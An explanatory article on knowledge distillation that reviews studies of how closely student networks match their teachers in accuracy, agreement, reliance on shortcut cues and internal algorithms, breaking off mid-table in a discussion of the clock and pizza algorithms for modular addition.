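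It isn't enough for the two networks to have begun training in the same place. Stanton and colleagues also gave students the random weights from which the teacher had started, before any training. Test agreement was 77.1%, compared with 77.2% for students with fresh random weights, over ten runs of each. The KL divergence was the same to within the variation between runs. (Shared starting weights do matter for whether hidden traits pass to a student, which is a separate question.)

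### How an imperfect copy can beat its teacher

Suppose the teacher's accuracy is $a$. On a share $g$ of the inputs the student is right and the teacher wrong, and on a share $l$ it is the other way round. The student's accuracy is then

$$b = a + g - l$$

A perfect copy of the teacher has $g = l = 0$. A student beats its teacher when $g > l$, which requires disagreeing with it. Stanton and colleagues report results for ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes, and for IMDB film reviews, which the models classify as positive or negative. In both cases, the student is a single network of the same kind as those that make up the teacher.

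| Data | Networks in the teacher | Teacher accuracy | Student accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1 | 74.8% | 75.3% | 85.5% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 76.7% | 75.6% | 88.4% |
| IMDB | 1 | 79.4% | 80.4% | 86.5% |
| IMDB | 5 | 82.2% | 81.2% | 90.8% |

Since a film review has only two possible labels, these figures are enough to work out $g$ and $l$. In self-distillation, the student corrected about 73 of the teacher's mistakes per 1,000 reviews and made about 63 new ones, so removing all the disagreements would have lowered its accuracy by about one percentage point. With the five-network teacher, the student corrected about 41 mistakes and made about 51 new ones, so removing the disagreements would have raised its accuracy by about one point.

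The effect therefore reverses for a much stronger teacher, which makes few mistakes for the student to correct and gives many correct answers that the student can get wrong. The CIFAR-100 experiment with artificial photographs shows the same reversal. As the distillation data grew, agreement rose in every case, but test accuracy fell when the teacher was a single ResNet-56 and rose slightly when it was an ensemble of three.

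Even with a strong teacher, the most faithful student isn't always the most accurate. In the experiment with the split training set, students distilled on the unseen half were more faithful but less accurate. *Student Capacity Moderates Knowledge Distillation Effectiveness* (2026), a more recent comparison of ResNet pairs, found that accuracy gains were concentrated in one type of student, while agreement was about the same for all pairs. Fidelity may still be worth having for its own sake. When Stanton and colleagues distilled ensembles, the most faithful student was always the best calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence most closely matched how often it was right.

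A student that fails to match its teacher can still learn much of that teacher's particular behaviour. Physicists use jet taggers to classify the sprays of particles produced in collisions. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) reports that distillation lowered the KL divergence from the teacher in all 30 teacher-student pairs, by more than half on average. When two teachers disagreed on a background jet, which a tagger should reject, a student was more likely to accept it if its own teacher did. Distillation generally removed many more mistakes than it added, but when a student would have outperformed its teacher without distillation, distillation pulled it towards the teacher's mistakes.

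### Exaggerated confidence

If the disagreements were random, we would not expect $g$ to exceed $l$. In *On student-teacher deviations in distillation*, Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues (2023) looked for a pattern. For each input, they compared the probabilities that the teacher and the student gave to the teacher's most likely class.

One study found that students tend to exaggerate the teacher's confidence. In all 18 of its image experiments, when the teacher gave its answer a low probability on a test image, the student tended to give that answer an even lower one. In most of these experiments, this also happened on the training images, where the student's only task was to match the teacher's probabilities. In many of the language experiments, the student was instead more confident than the teacher where the teacher was already confident. This exaggeration was absent in four language experiments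 with students of a different size from the teacher.

A student that is less confident than its teacher can give a different answer. For example, a teacher might give "otter" a probability of 0.40 and "beaver" 0.35. If the student lowers "otter" to 0.30 and divides the rest among the other answers in the teacher's proportions, "beaver" rises to 0.41 and becomes the student's answer. Many of the disagreements should therefore occur where the teacher was less confident and more often wrong.

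Nagarajan and colleagues trace the exaggeration to gradient descent, the method by which networks learn. They prove the result for linear regression, where training learns the strong patterns in the data faster than the weak ones. After training for a time $T$, the teacher has learned a share $1-e^{-\lambda T}$ of a pattern of strength $\lambda$ (here an eigenvalue of the data, unrelated to the mixing value above). A student that then trains on the teacher's outputs for a time $t$ learns

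$$(1-e^{-\lambda t})(1-e^{-\lambda T})$$

For a strong pattern with $\lambda T = 3$, the teacher learns 95% of the pattern, and a student trained for the same time learns 90%. For a weak pattern with $\lambda T = 0.5$, the teacher learns 39% and the student only 15%, because the student learns only part of what the teacher learned.

A student's failure to match its teacher on weak patterns can be useful, because those patterns include a lot of noise. One test used CIFAR-100 with wrong labels assigned at random to 20% of the training images. The teacher was less confident on these images, and the student was less confident still. The teacher, a ResNet-56, scored 69.8% on the test images, and a student of the same architecture scored 72.7%. With clean labels, the teacher scored 72.5% and the student 74.6%.

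Distillation can make a student less accurate if the teacher hasn't yet learned some weak but important patterns, because the student will learn even less of them. Nagarajan and colleagues trained one ResNet-56 teacher until it classified the whole CIFAR-100 training set correctly, and another that classified only half of it correctly. Distillation from the first teacher improved the student's accuracy, while distillation from the second reduced it. In recognising duplicate questions, a small language model that had fitted only 85% of its training data scored 83.5%, and its self-distilled student scored 82.5%.

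The theory describes a different obstacle from the one in the mixing experiment. In linear regression there is only one valley, and the student's share of each pattern approaches the teacher's as $t$ grows, so enough training would produce a perfect copy. A deep network can settle in the wrong valley, where further training may not help. Nagarajan and colleagues observed the same bias towards strong patterns in small neural networks, but their proof doesn't cover these networks, and their comparison of probabilities includes only the teacher's first choice.

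### Very long training on identical images

Beyer, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge distillation*, are much more optimistic. They argue that distillation works well if one treats it as matching the student's function to the teacher's, and that most earlier attempts had done this badly. A common shortcut is to compute the teacher's output once for each photograph and store it. During training, the student sees random crops of the photograph, but the stored output was computed from a different view. If a picture shows a dog with a ball and the crop contains only the ball, the student still learns to answer "dog". Beyer and colleagues ran the teacher on the same crop as the student, blended photographs using mixup, and trained for far longer than usual.

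The teacher was a large ResNet with 152 layers, and the student was a ResNet-50, which needs about a tenth of the computation. On ImageNet, the accuracy of students trained on stored teacher outputs peaked at 78.1% and fell to 77.0% after 9,600 epochs. With the full recipe, accuracy kept rising and reached 82.3%, compared with 83.0% for the teacher. On Flowers102, which has only 1,020 training photographs, the student scored 77.5% after 1,000 epochs and 96.9% after a million.

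They conclude that the student will match the teacher eventually, but they always report accuracy. They did not measure agreement. The bounds from the previous section show how much their accuracy figures imply about it:

| Dataset | Epochs | Student accuracy | Teacher accuracy | Possible agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers102 | 1,000,000 | 96.9% | 97.8% | 95–99% |
| Pets | 30,000 | 91.1% | 91.0% | 82–100% |
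| Food101 | 3,000 | 87.2% | 86.2% | 73–99% |
| ImageNet | 9,600 | 82.3% | 83.0% | 65–99% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 3,000 | 74.3% | 74.2% | 48–100% |

These figures guarantee high agreement only on Flowers102. On the other datasets, the student could be a close copy of the teacher, or it could have learned the task about equally well in its own way. On Food101, the student scored a point higher than the teacher, so it cannot be a perfect copy.

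Stanton and colleagues tried many of the same measures, including identical inputs, mixup and longer training. Student accuracy improved, but large differences in the outputs remained. Too little training probably doesn't explain those differences. An epoch on Flowers102 is so small that, with the batch sizes the two papers give, a million epochs on it and 5,000 epochs on CIFAR-100 both come to about 2 million updates of the student's weights. The comparison isn't perfect, because the CIFAR-100 run used a much smaller network and did not blend photographs.

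Results from Beyer and colleagues also suggest why students fall short. On Flowers102, students trained on stored teacher outputs reached a lower training loss than the other students but were less accurate on new images, as one would expect if 1,020 fixed examples are too few to determine how the teacher behaves on other images. On ImageNet, a more sophisticated optimiser reached in 1,200 epochs the accuracy that Adam reached in 4,800, which suggests that optimisation is a bottleneck. A student trained only on food photographs, using the teacher's probabilities for each pet breed, learned to tell the breeds apart with roughly 30% accuracy. Irrelevant images can therefore reveal something about a teacher, though far less than relevant ones. Beyer and colleagues released their code and trained models, so other researchers could measure the agreement between student and teacher directly.

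### Varying the amount of data

Both disputes, over data and over accuracy, look different when the student and teacher train on different amounts of data. Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, trained a teacher on a full dataset and then trained pairs of identical students on part of it. One student in each pair learned from the teacher's outputs and the other from the ordinary labels. On CIFAR-100, with a ResNet-18 as teacher and student, the accuracies were:

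| Share of the training data | Student trained on labels | Distilled student |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12.4% | 22.2% |
| 10% | 35.4% | 60.8% |
| 20% | 53.2% | 69.9% |
| 40% | 65.7% | 74.4% |
| 100% | 74.4% | 76.5% |

Self-distillation gained about 2 points when the student had the full dataset and 25 points when it had a tenth of the data. Softening the ordinary labels without a teacher gained about half a point at every dataset size, so the teacher's probabilities must contain useful information beyond their softness.

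Lanzillotta and colleagues also found that students with larger gains in accuracy agreed more with the teacher. They present this as a revision of Stanton and colleagues' conclusion, but the results seem compatible. Stanton and colleagues also found that fidelity and accuracy tend to rise together when the teacher is much stronger, as it is when trained on ten times as much data. Part of the correlation also follows from the upper limit on agreement. With a teacher that scores about 74%, a student that scores 35% can agree at most 61% of the time, while a student that scores 61% can agree up to 86% of the time.

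They then gave students up to 20 times as much data as the teacher had, using a synthetic version of CIFAR-10 (a similar dataset with ten classes) with almost 6 million images. As the data grew, the gap between student-teacher agreement on the distillation data and on test images shrank roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the amount of data. But agreement on both converged to a value below 100%, even when the student was larger than the teacher.

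This separates the two explanations. More data can remove the gap between training and test agreement. The remaining disagreement is on inputs the student trained on, as the optimisation explanation predicts. Lanzillotta and colleagues advise caution here, because they did not tune the training settings and they used the same image alterations for networks of very different capacity. They also trained for only 30 epochs, so longer training might raise the maximum agreement.

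Distillation loses its advantage as training data grows. In one set of experiments, students trained on ordinary labels overtook distilled ones once they had about as much data as the teacher, or sooner if the student was larger than the teacher. A distilled student's accuracy levelled off near the teacher's, while a student trained on labels could keep improving. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) reports a similar limit for language models and argues that it contradicts the advice to be patient when distilling. With very large amounts of text, distillation from the best choice of teacher only matched ordinary training on the same amount, and distillation from other teachers did worse.

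## Agreement on the data and agreement when the input changes

Suppose that training succeeds, and a student gives its teacher's answer on every image in the distillation data and on new images of the same kind. The two models may still respond differently when someone changes the images. A photograph of a cow usually shows grass as well as a cow, and a model can learn to answer "cow" from either. The argument goes:

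1. In the distillation data, more than one attribute of the input predicts the teacher's answer.
2. Models that rely on different attributes can therefore give the same answers on these data.
3. So agreement on these data doesn't show that student and teacher rely on the same attributes, or that they will still agree when the attributes no longer go together.

Suppose a teacher tells cows from camels by their shape, while one student answers "cow" whenever it sees grass and "camel" whenever it sees sand. The background matches the animal in 95% of the images. A second student uses shape, as the teacher does, but makes a random mistake on 5% of images.

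| Images | Agreement of the background student | Agreement of the careless shape student |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 95% |
| Background chosen by coin toss | 50% | 95% |
| Every cow on sand, every camel on grass | 0% | 95% |

The two students agree with the teacher equally often on the original images, but only one of them could replace it on images of cows in a desert. Among 1,000 original images, about 50 show an animal on the wrong background. The background student disagrees with the teacher on all 50, while the careless student disagrees on two or three. A tester would see this difference only by suspecting the background and picking out those 50 images.

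### When the argument holds

Models trained in the same way can differ like this. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many different models that do about equally well on new data of the same kind. They trained the same model repeatedly, changing only the random seed, and tested the resulting models on altered inputs.

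Fifty copies of a ResNet-50 averaged 75.9% accuracy on ImageNet, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the standard deviation was 2.4 points, roughly 20 times as large. On average, two copies disagreed on 16.0% of the ordinary ImageNet photographs and 50.9% of those in ObjectNet, which show familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. Some of that increase occurs because ObjectNet is harder. The copies classified only 25.9% of its photographs correctly, and two models that are both wrong can still disagree by giving different wrong answers.

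A language test gives more direct evidence about which attributes the copies used. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 copies of BERT, an older language model, to score how similar two sentences are. The copies performed about equally well on the test data, where their scores had correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 with human ratings. But when the sentences paired "a man" or "a woman" with a profession, some copies relied on gender much more than others. The correlation between a copy's gender associations and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

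None of these copies learned from another copy's outputs, so they show that the second step of the argument is realistic, but not how often distillation goes wrong in this way. The argument fails in several situations.

If the distillation data include enough cows on sand, a student that relies on the background will get a high loss on them, and training will push it towards using shape. In the example, 5% of the images already had this effect to some extent. Whether such a small share is enough depends on how training trades off a simple rule that is usually right against a harder rule that is always right.

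The argument also fails if the attributes aren't interchangeable. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. If the surgeons used information that isn't in the pictures, a model that doesn't use the ink can't be as accurate on those data as one that does. Every well-trained model, including the teacher and the student, will then rely on the ink. The student may copy the teacher faithfully, but the teacher will fail on unmarked skin.

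The teacher's probabilities can also separate attributes that its answers leave tied. Let $s$ measure how much the shape looks like a cow, from −1 for a clear camel to 1 for a clear cow, and let $b$ measure the same for the background. The teacher's score is simply $s$, and the student's is $w_1 s + w_2 b$. If every training image has $s = b = 1$ or $s = b = -1$, the student matches the teacher perfectly whenever

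$$w_1 + w_2 = 1$$

so it could go by shape alone, by background alone, or by any mixture of them. Now add one image of a half-hidden cow on grass, with $s = 0.6$ and $b = 1$. The teacher's score is 0.6, which gives a second equation:

$$0.6\,w_1 + w_2 = 0.6$$

The only solution to both is $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 0$, so the student has to rely on shape. The ordinary label for this image, "cow", would not have helped, because a student that relies on background also answers "cow".

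*What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (Ojha, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the general result for linear models. If the input has $m$ numbers, the teacher's scores on $m+1$ independent examples fix all of its weights, and a student that matches those scores must be the same model. Before the half-hidden cow was added, the examples were not independent. Deep networks are not linear, and a teacher that gives 0.9999 to every cow, clear or half-hidden, provides little information for separating the attributes. But the example shows that a student learns more about its teacher when the attributes vary separately in the data and the teacher's probabilities change as they do.

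Finally, even when several rules fit the data, student and teacher may learn the same one. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, point out that networks trained on the same data often end up with similar biases, because training favours simple rules. Agreement on the data is therefore somewhat better evidence of agreement when the input changes than the argument above suggests. This evidence is weaker when the distillation data differ from the teacher's training data, as they usually do when someone distills another organisation's model. The simplest cue available to the student may then be one that was absent from the teacher's training data.

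### What counts as a mechanism

To compare models on altered inputs, one needs a way to say which attributes a model relies on. Wu and colleagues call these the model's mechanism. Describe each input by a list of attributes $z = (z_1, \dots, z_d)$, such as shape and background, and let $g(z)$ be the image that has them. A model $f$ uses the mechanism $I$, which is a set of attributes, on that image if

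$$f(g(z')) = f(g(z)) \quad \text{for every } z' \text{ with } z'_I = z_I$$

If you keep the attributes in $I$ fixed and change the others in any way, the model's answer stays the same. On the cow photographs, the teacher's mechanism is {shape} and the student's is {background}.

Wu and colleagues say that a student which is cheaper to run but shares its teacher's mechanisms can serve as a faithful replacement. Relying on the same attributes isn't quite enough, because a student that answered "camel" to every cow shape and "cow" to every camel shape would use the mechanism {shape}, just like the teacher, while giving the opposite answers. A buyer should care about Wu and colleagues' stronger condition, that the student and teacher produce the same outputs on systematically altered inputs.

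Another gap in the definition is that the set of all attributes satisfies it for every model, because no attributes are left to change. The definition is informative only if we look for the smallest set that satisfies it, and there may be more than one. Suppose a spam filter flags a message if it contains a suspicious link or asks for a password, and its student checks only for links.

| Message contains | Teacher | Teacher's smallest sets | Student | Student's smallest set |
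|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link and password request | Flags | {link}, {password request} | Flags | {link} |
| Link only | Flags | {link} | Flags | {link} |
| Password request only | Flags | {password request} | Passes | {link} |
| Neither | Passes | {link, password request} | Passes | {link} |

When a message contains both a link and a password request, either one is enough for the teacher to flag it. A tester who recorded only {link} would conclude that the student uses the teacher's mechanism. The tester would see the difference by listing all the smallest sufficient sets, or by trying a message that only asks for a password.

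This example also shows the risk of changing one attribute at a time. If a message has both a link and a password request, the teacher still flags it when you delete either one. Only deleting both changes the result. Lubana and colleagues, whose work Wu and colleagues build on, argue that single changes are enough. They call a model invariant to an attribute if randomising it doesn't raise the model's loss, and state that a model invariant to each of two attributes must be invariant to changing both. But they assume that the attributes vary independently, so that messages with only one warning sign also occur in the data. Their claim can fail when attributes always occur together. For example, if three cues always match and a model takes a majority vote, changing one cue never affects the answer, but changing two does. Since shortcuts arise when cues occur together, a tester should change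 cues together as well as one at a time.

The result also depends on which attributes the tester lists. If the list contains only shape and background, replacing a cow with a camel changes the fur's texture as well as the animal's shape. A model that relies on texture will then appear to rely on shape, and may change its answer if the camel is shaved. There is no complete list of attributes for natural photographs, so in practice a claim that two models share their mechanisms covers only the attributes that the tester thought to change.

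The definition concerns only behaviour, however long the list of attributes. Wu and colleagues deliberately leave out how the network produces its answers, so a student could meet the definition for every attribute even if its circuits, the heads and layers that compute its answers, differ from the teacher's.

### Experiments with planted cues

Wu and colleagues avoided the problem of an incomplete list by making images whose useful attributes they chose themselves. Each image, called a domino, joins a photograph from CIFAR-10 to a picture of clothing from Fashion-MNIST, which also has ten classes. They paired the classes by number, so a car, for example, always appears with trousers. A patch of random pixels also covers part of the photograph, in a position that depends on the class. A model can therefore find the right answer from the photograph, the clothing or the position of the patch.

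They removed cues to make seven kinds of dataset, each with at least one of the three cues. They trained a teacher on each kind and distilled each teacher on every kind, which gives 49 combinations. They then tested every student on all seven kinds, for 343 results per distillation method, and repeated each run with three random seeds. The experiments used self-distillation between ResNet-18 networks, with no label term in the distillation loss.

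With ordinary distillation, students usually relied on the patch. When it was present in both the teacher's training data and the distillation data, they learned to use it with nearly 100% accuracy and largely ignored the photograph. Wu and colleagues call this simplicity bias, a tendency to learn the easiest rule that fits. In this case the teachers had the same bias, which a faithful student should reproduce, so the students' reliance on the patch wasn't a failure of fidelity.

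The stronger evidence comes from combinations where the two datasets had different cues. Students could learn to use the clothing even when their teachers had never seen it, as long as it matched the patch in the distillation data. The teacher found the right class from the patch, and the student learned about the clothing by using the teacher's answers as labels. Student and teacher could agree on the distillation data, but when an image had only the clothing, the student could still name the class while the teacher had no basis for an answer.

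A second experiment varied how often the cues agreed. Each input was a string of bits, part of which specified a group of the other bits. The label was whether that group contained an odd or even number of ones. A separate, shorter group gave an easier version of the task, and its answer matched the label in a chosen share of the distillation data. Wu and colleagues distilled a teacher that had learned only the hard task into students, then tested the students on strings where the easy answer was random.

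In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the students never learned the hard task when the easy answer matched in every distillation example. They learned it at every smaller share tested, but took longer as the share grew. This held for both simple networks and a small transformer, the type of network used in language models. The result is consistent with the argument, since examples where the cues conflict are enough to rule out the easy rule. In a realistic dataset, however, such examples may be too rare, or the training too short, for the student to learn from them.

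### Matching slopes and features

If the teacher's outputs at the training points don't settle which attribute the student uses, the student could learn from something more than those outputs. Wu and colleagues tried two methods. Jacobian matching also compares how the outputs would change if the input changed slightly. The Jacobian $J(x)$ is a table of slopes, one for each output probability and each number in the input. Write $J_p$ for the teacher's and $J_q$ for the student's. The loss is

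$$L = \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) + \beta\,\|J_q(x) - J_p(x)\|_2^2$$

where $\beta$ sets the weight of the new term.

In the cow example, suppose the teacher's score is $s$, the student's is $b$, and the two are equal in every training image. But the teacher's slopes with respect to shape and background are (1, 0), and the student's are (0, 1). The squared distance between these slopes is 2, so the new term detects a difference that the old one misses.

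Srinivas and Fleuret (2018), in *Knowledge Transfer with Jacobian Matching*, show that this is equivalent to distilling on inputs with a little random noise. If $\xi$ is noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, then for small $\sigma$

$$\mathbb{E}_\xi \sum_i \big(p_i(x+\xi) - q_i(x+\xi)\big)^2 \approx \sum_i \big(p_i(x) - q_i(x)\big)^2 + \sigma^2 \sum_i \|\nabla p_i(x) - \nabla q_i(x)\|^2$$

In the example, noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ makes the shape and background values differ slightly, so the expected squared difference between the two scores is 2 × 0.1² = 0.02.

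The example makes the method look better than it is, because its inputs are shape and background directly. A real network receives pixels, and replacing grass with sand changes thousands of them by a lot, whereas the slopes describe only tiny changes. *Diversity Matters When Learning From Ensembles* (2021) makes a related objection to the noisy version. Realistic images occupy a small part of the space of possible pixel values, so random noise mostly produces images unlike any photograph, and the teacher's response to them is uninformative.

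In the domino experiments, Jacobian matching made students slightly less likely to learn cues that appeared only in the distillation data and slightly more likely to learn cues that appeared only in the teacher's training data. Both changes bring the student closer to the teacher, even when they reduce accuracy. But the KL divergence on test images fell when the two datasets had the same cues and rose when they had different ones, which is when the method would be most useful. The results were clearer in the bit-string experiment, where students trained with Jacobian matching learned the hard task faster, as long as some distillation examples lacked the easy cue.

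The other method, contrastive distillation, compares the features in each network's second-to-last layer. It is a mild form of training on internal states. Write $u_t$ and $u_s$ for the teacher's and student's features. A small additional network, the critic, estimates the probability $h$ that a pair of features came from the same input. For every matching pair, training uses $N$ mismatched ones, and it adjusts the student and the critic together to maximise

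$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{same input}}\big[\log h(u_t, u_s)\big] + N\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{different inputs}}\big[\log\big(1 - h(u_t, u_s)\big)\big]$$

The critic usually has the form

$$h(u_t, u_s) = \frac{\exp(r_t \cdot r_s/\tau)}{\exp(r_t \cdot r_s/\tau) + N/|D|}$$

Here $r_t$ and $r_s$ are the teacher's and student's features, projected to the same number of dimensions and scaled to length 1, $\tau$ is a temperature, and $|D|$ is the number of distillation examples. The objective is high when the student's features for an image point in the same direction as the teacher's features for that image, and in a different direction from the teacher's features for other images. A student can no longer succeed by giving every cow the same answer, because it has to distinguish one cow from another as the teacher does.

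Of the three methods, contrastive distillation gave the lowest KL divergence from the teacher. It also strongly reduced the student's use of the patch when only one of the two datasets contained it. But training was slow, and Wu and colleagues report an accuracy penalty of about 40%. Students sometimes learned planted cues less well even when both datasets contained them, which made the students less faithful if the teacher relied on those cues.

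Surprisingly, the students with the lowest accuracy were also closest to their teachers, possibly because KL divergence penalizes confident disagreement much more than uncertainty. Suppose the teacher is sure of one class out of ten. A student that gives every class a probability of 0.1 has a KL divergence of 2.3 from it, while a student that is sure of another class and gives the teacher's class 0.001 has a divergence of 6.9. Students that had learned less might therefore score well by being unsure. Agreement figures for the same tests would help settle this.

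Wu and colleagues suggest that longer training might remove the accuracy penalty, citing the very long runs by Beyer and colleagues, but they did not test this. They also warn that the effects of these methods vary with the kind of data, so readers should not treat the results as general. The planted cues are much cleaner than the cues in ordinary photographs, and all the domino networks had the same architecture.

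### What students learn without being shown it

Ojha and colleagues found that students trained on natural photographs pick up some of the teacher's responses to changes the students never saw. They trained a ResNet-50 teacher on ImageNet photographs with randomly altered brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, so that it learned to ignore colour changes. They then distilled it into a ResNet-18 using photographs in their normal colours. They tested each model by comparing its answer to each photograph with its answer to a recoloured version.

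| Model | Same answer after recolouring |
|---|---|
| Teacher | 92.5% |
| Student trained without a teacher | 71.3% |
| Student distilled on the teacher's probabilities | 82.1% |
| Student distilled with the contrastive method | 79.5% |

Ordinary distillation closed about half the gap between the teacher and a student trained alone. To check whether any distilled student would have become steadier, whatever its teacher had learned, Ojha and colleagues repeated the experiment with a teacher that had not trained on altered colours. Its students changed their answers considerably more often, so the first students did learn their steadiness from their particular teacher.

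They also found that distilled students shared more of their teacher's vulnerability to adversarial images, which are images altered slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. Among images that fooled a ResNet-50 teacher, 44.2% also fooled a ResNet-18 trained alone, and between 48% and 52% fooled the distilled students. In another pair of networks, images made to fool an unrelated network fooled distilled and undistilled students about equally, which suggests that the distilled students had learned weaknesses specific to their teacher. The effect is small, though, and about half the images that fooled the teacher did not fool its student.

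The type of network also mattered. When the teacher was a vision transformer and the student a ResNet-18, distillation did not make the student noticeably more vulnerable to adversarial images made to fool the teacher. Invariance to colour also transferred less well from a transformer to a ResNet. The rules that are easy to learn may differ between architectures.

In a further experiment, Ojha and colleagues trained a teacher to read handwritten digits in grey, on coloured backgrounds and on patches of natural photographs, but trained the students only on the grey digits. They then measured how closely each student's decision boundaries, where its answer changes from one digit to another, overlapped with the teacher's. On the coloured digits, overlap was 0.42 for a student trained alone and 0.67 for one distilled on the teacher's probabilities. On the grey digits, the figures were 0.91 and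 0.93. Testing only on familiar data can therefore understate both how much distillation transfers and how much it fails to transfer.

These results are compatible with those of Wu and colleagues. In ImageNet, colour and lighting vary a great deal among photographs of the same object, and the teacher's probabilities may or may not change with them. A student that matches those probabilities therefore learns something about how the teacher treats colour, just as the half-hidden cow separated shape from background. In the dominoes, the planted cues always occurred together, so matching the teacher's outputs did little to steer the student towards one cue over another.

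The two papers also use different standards. Ojha and colleagues mostly ask whether a distilled student is more like the teacher than an undistilled one is, while Wu and colleagues ask whether the student uses exactly the cues the teacher uses. A student that closes half the gap between an undistilled student and the teacher passes the first test but fails the second, and the remaining gap matters more to a buyer who needs a replacement.

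### Tests on language models

Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025), in *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, ran a similar comparison with image networks and two families of language models, BERT and T5. In one task, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. In the usual training data, MNLI, sentence pairs that share most of their words usually have the answer "yes". The test set HANS removes this shortcut. For example, "The judge thanked the lawyer" shares every word with "The lawyer thanked the judge" but does not imply it.

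Cheng and colleagues distilled models of five sizes into smaller ones. Many of the teachers had been trained with methods meant to stop them from using shortcuts. Students of the largest teachers agreed with them more on ordinary test data than on harder data without the shortcut. Averaged over the text and image tasks, students scored 5.1 points below their teachers on ordinary data and 7.3 points below them on the harder data. Distilled students did better on ordinary data than students of the same size trained without a teacher, but most of this gain disappeared on the harder text data, where the two groups scored within about a point of each other.

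The smallest students showed the reverse pattern, agreeing with their teachers more on the harder data. They weren't necessarily more faithful there. If a weak teacher and a weak student both answer "yes" whenever the words overlap, they will agree on almost every pair in HANS and both get half of them wrong. That would also explain why agreement fell as the teachers became larger, since a larger teacher is less likely to depend on the overlap.

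Changing the training data helped most. When Cheng and colleagues trained both teacher and student on text chosen to weaken the shortcuts, and on images with equal numbers from each group, the gap between them on the harder data fell from 7.3 points to 5.4. Starting the student from some of the teacher's weights reduced the gap only to 6.5. These are gaps in accuracy rather than agreement, and better data may have changed the teacher as much as the student. BERT and T5 are small and old by current standards, and they only chose between a few labels in these tests. A chat model that writes long answers has many more attributes to rely on, and a tester has to decide which of them to change.

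## The same function computed in different ways

A student that gave its teacher's output on every possible input, altered or not, could still reach those outputs by different steps. In 1982 David Marr, who studied vision in people and machines, separated what an information-processing device computes from how it does so by describing any such device at three levels. The top level covers what the device computes and why. A cash register adds prices, because the total shouldn't depend on the order in which the cashier rings up the goods. The middle level covers how the register represents numbers and the algorithm, or sequence of steps, by which it adds them. The bottom level is the hardware. A child who adds on paper and carries the tens may use the same algorithm as the register, on very different hardware.

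The claim that teacher and student agree, even on altered inputs, is at the top level, while the claim that they share an internal computation is at the middle level.

### Two ways to sort a list

Insertion sort takes the items of a list one at a time and puts each in its place among those already sorted. Merge sort splits the list in half, sorts each half in the same way, and then combines them by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front items. Given 4, 3, 2, 1, both return 1, 2, 3, 4. On the way, insertion sort reaches 2, 3, 4, 1, while merge sort reaches 3, 4, 1, 2. On a list of 1,024 names, they also need different numbers of comparisons:

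| Starting order | Insertion sort | Merge sort |
|---|---|---|
| Already sorted | 1,023 | 5,120 |
| Reversed | 523,776 | 5,120 |

Procedures that give the same outputs for the same inputs are weakly equivalent. Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, defines strong equivalence by adding a condition on the states in between. Each intermediate state $S$ of one procedure must have exactly one counterpart $f(S)$ in the other, and the counterparts must follow one another in the same order:

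$$\text{if } S_1 \to S_2, \text{ then } f(S_1) \to f(S_2)$$

The two sorting procedures are weakly but not strongly equivalent. Even a trivial extra step is enough to break strong equivalence. In one of Buller's examples, one program finishes its calculation by adding $n$ and another by adding $2n - n$. They always give the same result, but the second program must compute $2n$ first.

Pylyshyn (1984), in *Constraining Functional Architecture*, argued that psychologists can tell weakly equivalent procedures apart without looking inside them, by observing how the amount of work varies with the input. Reversing the list makes insertion sort do 512 times as many comparisons but makes no difference to merge sort, so they can't be the same algorithm. Pylyshyn considered a matching pattern of work necessary for strong equivalence, but not sufficient.

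Buller describes a memory experiment of this kind, which Sternberg published in 1966. People saw a list of one to six digits and then decided whether a particular digit had been on it. They took longer when the list was longer, but the digit's position in the list made no difference. This suggests that they searched the whole list even after finding the digit.

Timing reveals less about a neural network, which typically does about the same amount of arithmetic on every input of a given length. Researchers can record its internal values instead, but they still have to decide what counts as one step. A 12-layer student can't match a 48-layer teacher layer by layer. Pylyshyn allows a fixed series of operations in one program to correspond to a single operation in another, so one of the student's layers might correspond to four of the teacher's. But if we keep grouping operations until each network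 is a single step, every weakly equivalent pair counts as strongly equivalent.

### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues found neural networks that solve the same problem by different algorithms. They trained small transformers to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 59. This is the same kind of addition as on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1.

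Both algorithms start by placing the numbers around a circle, as on a clock face. The clock algorithm adds the angles. Ten o'clock is at 300° and three o'clock is at 90°. Their sum is 390°, a full turn plus 30°, so the answer is 1.

The pizza algorithm finds the point halfway between the two numbers. For 10 and 3, this midpoint lies inside the circle at 15°, and doubling that angle gives 30°. For 6 and 7, which also add up to 1, the midpoint is on the other side of the circle, at 195°. Doubling gives 390°, which is 30° again. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, so the network only has to find the nearest line. The points nearest to each line form two opposite pizza slices.

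The clock algorithm must multiply its inputs together, which a transformer can do with attention, the component that controls how it combines tokens. The pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which ordinary layers compute easily. One simple way to double an angle $t$ uses the approximation $|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t$.

Each algorithm gives every possible answer $c$ a score, or logit, and chooses the highest. With $w$ as the angle between successive numbers (30° on the clock face), the scores are

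$$\text{clock: } \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big) \qquad \text{pizza: } \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

The extra factor in the pizza score is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. It doesn't change which answer scores highest unless it is zero, which happens when the two numbers are directly opposite each other:

| Sum | Clock score for the right answer | Pizza score for the right answer |
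|---|---|---|
| 6 + 7 = 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
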